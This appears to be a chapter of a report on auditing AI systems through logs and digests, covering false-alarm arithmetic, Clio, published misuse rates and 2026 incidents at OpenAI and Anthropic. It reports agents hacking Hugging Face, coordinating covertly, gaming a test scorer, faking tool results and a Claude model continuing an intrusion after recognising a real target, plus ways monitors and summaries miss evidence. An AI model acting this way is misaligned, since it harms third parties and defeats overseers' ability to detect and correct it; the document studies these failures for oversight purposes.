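The diagnosis figures largely reflect how Lim built the simulation. Lim counted a failure as diagnosable if the available evidence met a set standard, and treated complete logs as stronger evidence than partial ones. The simulation also used only 20 selected combinations of access conditions, which varied in other ways, such as whether the operator could block an action before it happened, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of logging. It illustrates how missing logs could make failures harder to explain, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how many real failures a partial log would hide.

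Complete records don't guarantee good verdicts either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with full research transcripts did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.588.

### From common violations to rare ones

None of the experiments on ledgers or selective auditing tested rare violations, which a certificate has to cover. *Write Once, Check Many* excluded policies with too few violations to measure, and agents broke each remaining atomic policy in 10 to 65 percent of the trajectories to which it applied. One of the excluded policies prohibited sharing passwords and other credentials. The two models that labelled the full records agreed on no violations of it, but a separate scan of the 300 trajectories found one, in which the agent had published a conference's Wi-Fi password in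 a blog post.

When violations are rare, almost all records are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose ten records in a million contain a violation, and a reader catches 80 percent of violations but also flags 1 percent of harmless records. It flags 8 violations and about 10,000 harmless records, so only about one flag in 1,250 is correct.

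The next table applies the same calculation to error rates from the two studies. For the ledger study, the researchers chose each threshold on half of the SHADE-Arena data and measured errors on the other half. The fourth column assumes that one record in five contains a violation, which is closer to the conditions in the experiments.

| Method | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Correct flags if 1 in 5 records has a violation | Hits and false alarms if 10 in a million do |
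|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose ledger, atomic policies | 77.8% | 1.3% | 94% | 8 and 13,000 |
| Full record with 31B model, atomic policies | 83.5% | 1.5% | 93% | 8 and 15,000 |
| Prose ledger, compositional policies | 59.9% | 4.9% | 75% | 6 and 49,000 |
| Selective audit | 72.8% | 5.9% | 76% | 7 and 59,000 |
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 63% | 8 and 118,000 |

Nobody has tested whether these error rates apply to ordinary logs. They might be lower, because much ordinary traffic involves no sensitive action. Even if they were ten times lower, there would still be hundreds or thousands of false alarms for each hit.

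AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common violations are. At an AUC of 0.777, a harmless record outranks a record with a violation 22.3 percent of the time. If a million records contain ten violations, an auditor who works down from the most suspicious record would on average review about 223,000 harmless ones before reaching any given violation.

Confirming one of the eight hits would refute a claim that no violation occurred. To support the claim, the auditor would have to clear every flag, and even a month without violations would produce about 10,000 flags. At the reading speed assumed for the running example, a person would need about an hour and a half to read a record as long as SHADE-Arena's, so reading 10,000 of them would take seven or eight working years. In the month with ten violations, two would also go unflagged.

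A second model could reread the flagged records in full. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, and the combined sensitivity would fall to 64 percent. But the mistakes aren't independent. On the policy about unmentioned recipients, every system's most confident false alarms involved agents that had emailed contacts by name, with no address in the record of the sent message. The scripts counted those cases as harmless, and a second model would probably flag them again.

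If ten records in a million contain the behaviour, a reader with 80 percent sensitivity can flag at most eight harmless records per million if at least half of its flags are to be correct. By the rule of three, confirming a false alarm rate that low takes about 375,000 harmless records with no false alarms. The largest set for any policy in the ledger study had 300 records, and even zero false alarms in 300 harmless records would rule out only rates above 1 percent.

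### The missing experiment

Researchers would have to plant violations at known low rates in a large log to find out whether a digest can support a certificate about rare events. One team would first choose the software that writes the digest, its instructions and the digest's maximum length, and publish a hash of these choices. Another team would then prepare several versions of a log with a million records, some with no planted violations and others with one, ten, 100 or 1,000. The first team's software would write a digest of each version without being given the rules. The auditors would receive the rules only after the digests were written, and would give a verdict on each version without knowing how many violations it contained.

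The main results would be how often the auditors certified a version with violations, how often they rejected a clean one, and how much time they spent on false alarms. The researchers could also look up each missed violation in the digest to see whether the writer left out the evidence or the reader overlooked it, and so which of them needs to improve.

The log might also contain real violations that nobody planted. A script could find these in advance for rules about recipients or payments, as in the ledger study. No such script exists for dangerous text, so specialists would have to review the flags, and any real violation that everyone missed would count as harmless.

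Part of the experiment could be much smaller. If the writer handles each record separately, violations elsewhere in the log can't affect its ledger, so researchers could measure sensitivity on a few hundred planted cases and false alarms on a large set of harmless records. The low rate of violations does matter when one summary covers thousands of records, because the writer may describe what is common and leave out what happened once. It may also matter for human readers, who could become careless after hundreds of false alarms.

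The planted cases should include those that ledgers handle badly, such as harmful message text and evidence deep inside a long output, as well as requests in other languages and requests split across several records. In a harder version, the team that plants the violations would know the instructions given to the writer and try to get the writer to leave out the evidence.

Writing ledgers for a million records as long as SHADE-Arena's would take about 32 billion tokens, and each rule would add about 2 billion. But the versions of the log would share almost all their records, so the writer would have to process each shared record only once.

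## What deployed systems and incidents have shown

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but AI companies already publish digests of their real traffic. They have also had to search their own logs after serious incidents, especially in the summer of 2026, and their reports describe which records helped.

### Clio drops small groups

Anthropic's Clio turns a large set of conversations into a map of topics that staff can browse without reading the conversations (Tamkin et al., 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops any group with too few different accounts or conversations, because a small group might identify someone.

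This rule protects users by removing rare behaviour. Suppose the minimum is 100 accounts, and all 1,000 dangerous interactions in the running example come from 40 accounts. If the software puts these interactions in a separate group, the map omits that group. If it adds them to a larger group, such as chemistry homework, the group's description will fit the homework. An auditor who sees no group about nerve agents can't distinguish either case from a month without dangerous interactions.

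Sampling makes rare cases even harder to find. Anthropic's first published analysis covered one million conversations. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, a sample that size would contain one on average. Anthropic also tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. That is good enough to learn what most people use Claude for, but a method can score well on this test and still lose every rare case.

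Grouping conversations reveals some misuse that can't be seen in any single one. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless. An auditor could use the same method to look for requests split across many accounts, if there were enough accounts to meet the minimum for a group.

### Published rates and who checks them

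*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. About 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01 percent of messages.

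Although these rates describe what users write and the running example is about what the model writes, both are hard to measure for the same reason. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, the measured rate will be 0.01 percent even in a week when nobody shows any sign of psychosis. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. The announcement mentions no outside audit of the figures, though clinicians helped the company grade the model's replies and agreed with one another in 71 to 77 percent of cases.

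Social media offers a precedent for an outside check. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reviewers label a random sample of content views to estimate the share that involve posts against its rules. For some of the rarest violations, such as terrorist content, Meta has published only an upper limit, for example 0.05 percent of views. A random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would support a limit of that size. A service with one billion interactions could meet the same limit and still have 500,000 dangerous ones.

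In 2022 the accounting firm EY assessed the metrics in Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. It concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly according to Meta's own criteria and that the company's internal controls worked. An auditor of an AI system could do the same for a published rate by checking how the provider draws its sample, whether reviewers follow the rule and whether the arithmetic is right. This would make the rate much more credible, but an upper limit of 0.05 percent would still not show that the behaviour never occurs.

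The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor judges whether the platform meets its legal duties, which include publishing the error rates of its automated moderation. A platform can pass the audit and still host illegal posts, because the law doesn't require it to be free of them.

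### What 20 million conversations could show

The ChatGPT logs in the copyright suit are a far larger sample than most auditors could expect to get. If 20 million randomly picked conversations contained no dangerous output, and the reviewers missed nothing, auditors could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 6.7 million. A log of 20 billion conversations could still contain as many as 3,000 dangerous ones.

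The result would also be an average over 24 months. If the sample were spread evenly, each month would contribute about 833,000 conversations, and finding no cases in a month would rule out only rates above one in 280,000 for that month. The early months probably contribute fewer conversations, because ChatGPT had fewer users then. The sample ends in November 2024, so it doesn't cover later models.

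Reading every conversation at three minutes each would take one person 500 years, so the readers would need a classifier, and its sensitivity would limit what they could conclude. The plaintiffs have an easier task because software can compare replies with the text of newspaper articles, while most dangerous outputs have no reference text to compare against.

### How OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in

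Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time. But people at the company had seen warning signs for weeks.

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through a shared software repository. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the repository unavailable, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt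 it, but the incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored with an outside company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after its own investigation. Hugging Face's records also included the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. On 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

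The missing step was therefore a comparison with records that OpenAI did not write. That comparison would have needed very few bits. If both companies had kept a list of hashes of the stolen credentials and had a reason to compare them, the hashes would have been enough to find the overlap, as with the hashed watch-list in the running example.

OpenAI's reasoning monitor, which reads what models write while they work through a task, had historically covered mainly the internal use of coding agents. Research runs such as these tests received less attention, so the company's published count of zero highest-severity alerts among coding agents gives little information about those runs. A digest needs to list the systems it leaves out, because readers can easily take "our internal agents" to mean all of them.

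OpenAI has since extended this monitoring. It says the current version would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested it on an incident whose outcome it already knew. A 24-hour paging system must also raise few enough false alarms that staff take each page seriously, and OpenAI does not report the false alarm rate on ordinary research runs.

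### The records METR received

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its three outside investigators' two main sources of evidence. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files that the agents had cut into pieces. The other was a set of transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

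OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then another 200. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

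After this result, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. This time it included every run by the two models involved that mentioned the message board during the week of the incident. The investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93, identified the agent but not the action for six, and could not explain the remaining one.

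This example shows how an auditor can test completeness by comparing two records of the same events. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95 percent of the messages. The sample supports a slightly weaker conclusion. With one miss in 100, almost 5 percent of the messages, or about 3,000, could be missing at 95 percent confidence. The test also covers only agents that posted on this board. The investigators found some communication elsewhere, which they believe was a small share of the total.

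Many transcripts had gaps even though OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them. When the software reset an agent's environment, it could wipe the recent part of the transcript, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. The investigators estimate that resets removed the record of 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after discovering the board. The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times.

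### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

Nobody could read all of this material in the time available. METR's team used fixed text patterns to sort the messages into types such as questions and replies, and a language model to sort them by project. The team also ran 12 searches across the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. In each search, the model GPT-5.6 Sol went through every section, listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model then examined the results and wrote reports. People read selected passages and many of the messages. The model calls cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

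The team established from this that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These conclusions draw on many messages and transcripts that support one another, so an occasional mistake by the model would not overturn them.

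The team's negative findings are less certain. It reports that no agent tried to alert a human and that only three to six considered it. Both results rest on one search by a model whose sensitivity nobody measured, so the search could have missed an attempted warning. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks, has the same limitation, and METR says its searches can't rule out stronger examples.

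There were reasons to doubt GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. It invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and its summaries sometimes adopted an agent's flattering view of its own actions. It had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The team found no case in which it lied about the transcripts, but wasn't confident it would have detected one. The model also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several searches nobody had time to read much of the output.

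At least 96 transcripts also showed false actions or results, because agents had interfered with the software that carried out their tool calls. All the cases the team found were small experiments. An early search for deception missed this behaviour entirely, and the later search designed to find it still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

Zhao and colleagues assumed that the audited party never invents actions, and this case breaks that assumption. A summary of these transcripts would have repeated the false results. The agents' preparations for the interference did appear in the transcripts, but a summary could have mentioned them only if its writer had recognised what they were for.

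The two reports disagree about how far the tampering went. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The two organisations may mean different logs, or may use "affected" differently, but neither report settles this. The reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

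Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had gained enough control of the surrounding systems to make deleting or editing entries feasible. METR considers such changes unlikely, because the agents had little reason to make them and the attempts it saw had failed. If an outside party had stored a fingerprint of the board every hour, the investigators could have checked for changes instead of estimating how likely they were.

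Many questions were outside the agreed scope, such as whether the agents had attacked anyone else for unrelated reasons, whether similar incidents had occurred before, and how well OpenAI had responded. The report doesn't address these questions, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that there were no such attacks or earlier incidents.

### How Anthropic found four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for runs that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

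The runs should have had no internet access, and Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. Even a random sample of 10,000 runs would have had only a 36 percent chance of including any of the six.

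The count soon turned out to be too low. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

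The error was in the list of what to search, so even a reader with perfect judgment who went through all 141,006 runs would have reported three incidents. The error came to light because the company had to give the material to an outside party, which is an argument for outside review even when the reviewer finds nothing.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 9 September disclosure, the company found no cases beyond the four. This is strong evidence that there were not many similar intrusions that left an obvious address in the transcript, but weaker evidence about any that did not.

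### Would a digest have held the evidence?

The digests in the next table are hypothetical, so the entries are inferences from the companies' reports, assuming that somebody chose the type of digest before the incident and deleted the full log afterwards.

| Digest | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | No | No |
| List of security alerts | In part: it would show early alerts, but not the break-in | No, because nobody noticed anything |
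| Prose summary of each run | Probably, though details could get lost in such long runs | Uncertain, because the writer might take real targets for simulated ones |
| Outside addresses contacted, recorded at the edge of the network | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the full log | No | No |

A prose summary could have hidden an intrusion in one of Anthropic's tests, where the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. The summary "the agent entered the company's database" would have been accurate, but it would have looked like a success in the exercise. To recognise the intrusion, a reader would have needed the database's address and a list of the test's addresses. The summary's writer would have had no reason to keep the address, because the instructions said that everything was a simulation.

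In its reasoning during all four runs against that company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real, but it continued anyway. In another incident, a newer research model reached the same conclusion and stopped. A summary of actions alone would not have shown that the two models responded differently to the same conclusion.

A list of the outside addresses contacted would have been short and would have settled the question in both companies' cases. For runs that should have no internet access, a single bit recording whether anything left the network would be enough. But the list has to be recorded at the network's edge. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service, so a record of each agent's direct connections might have shown only harmless-looking contact with that service.

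This digest works because the rule was known in advance. It would not detect the nerve-agent recipe, which leaves the network in an ordinary reply to an ordinary user. A record of addresses alone also can't show why an agent acted. Investigators needed the full transcripts to learn that OpenAI's agents were trying to understand the scorer.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

The frequency of these incidents, six runs in 141,006, can't be applied to customers' agents, or even to other internal work. The runs were cybersecurity tests in which the models had instructions to break into systems and lacked the safeguards of the public versions. The figure is also incomplete, because the fourth incident was not among the runs that Anthropic had counted.

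Adding up known incidents from different companies doesn't show how many have occurred. People learn of an incident when a victim notices, a system breaks down or a company decides to search. Ten known incidents suggest a total of about 11 if people learn of 90 percent of them, but about 100 if they learn of only 10 percent. The known cases don't show which share is closer to the truth. Neither organisation Anthropic reached had noticed its intrusion, which suggests that victims can't be relied on to notice.

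In a letter of 2 September, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested. It had also not told him how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment in which it is supposed to run. To give that number, Anthropic would need a definition of such an action, a complete list of internal runs and a check with known sensitivity. It has since moved closer to a complete list. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that monitoring of stored records now covers most other forms of internal agent use, which still leaves some out.

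METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A shared register would make it easier to compare their causes. To estimate how often incidents occur, each company would also have to report how many runs it searched, how it chose them and how many planted incidents its search detected. Without those figures, the company that searches most thoroughly will appear to have the worst record.

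### The records that law will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, after changes made in 2026 this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

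The article calls for records of events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use, but it leaves most of the detail to the provider and doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include at least the time of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use these records to test a specific claim about matches. For most other systems, two providers could both comply and keep very different records.

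The Act would probably not have required logs of the 2026 tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers would have to determine whether that exception covers a test that escapes into the real world. A general chat service, like the one in the running example, isn't automatically a high-risk system, so Article 12 may not apply to it.

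The minimum retention period of six months would also have been too short for one of the incidents, because Anthropic did not find the relevant transcripts from January 2026 until August. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would no longer have had those transcripts, and its report of three incidents would have gone uncorrected.

Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, could fill in some of what the law leaves open. Another draft, from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, covers how agents obtain permission to act. Its seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action the agent requested but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only these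 fields would show that an agent had contacted a server, but not whether the server belonged to the test or to Hugging Face.

Illinois plans to go beyond record-keeping by adding audits from 2028 under its law SB 315. Auditors there will face the same choice METR's team faced in August. They can accept the transcripts the company selects, or they can ask for a second record and trace a hundred random entries from one record to the other.
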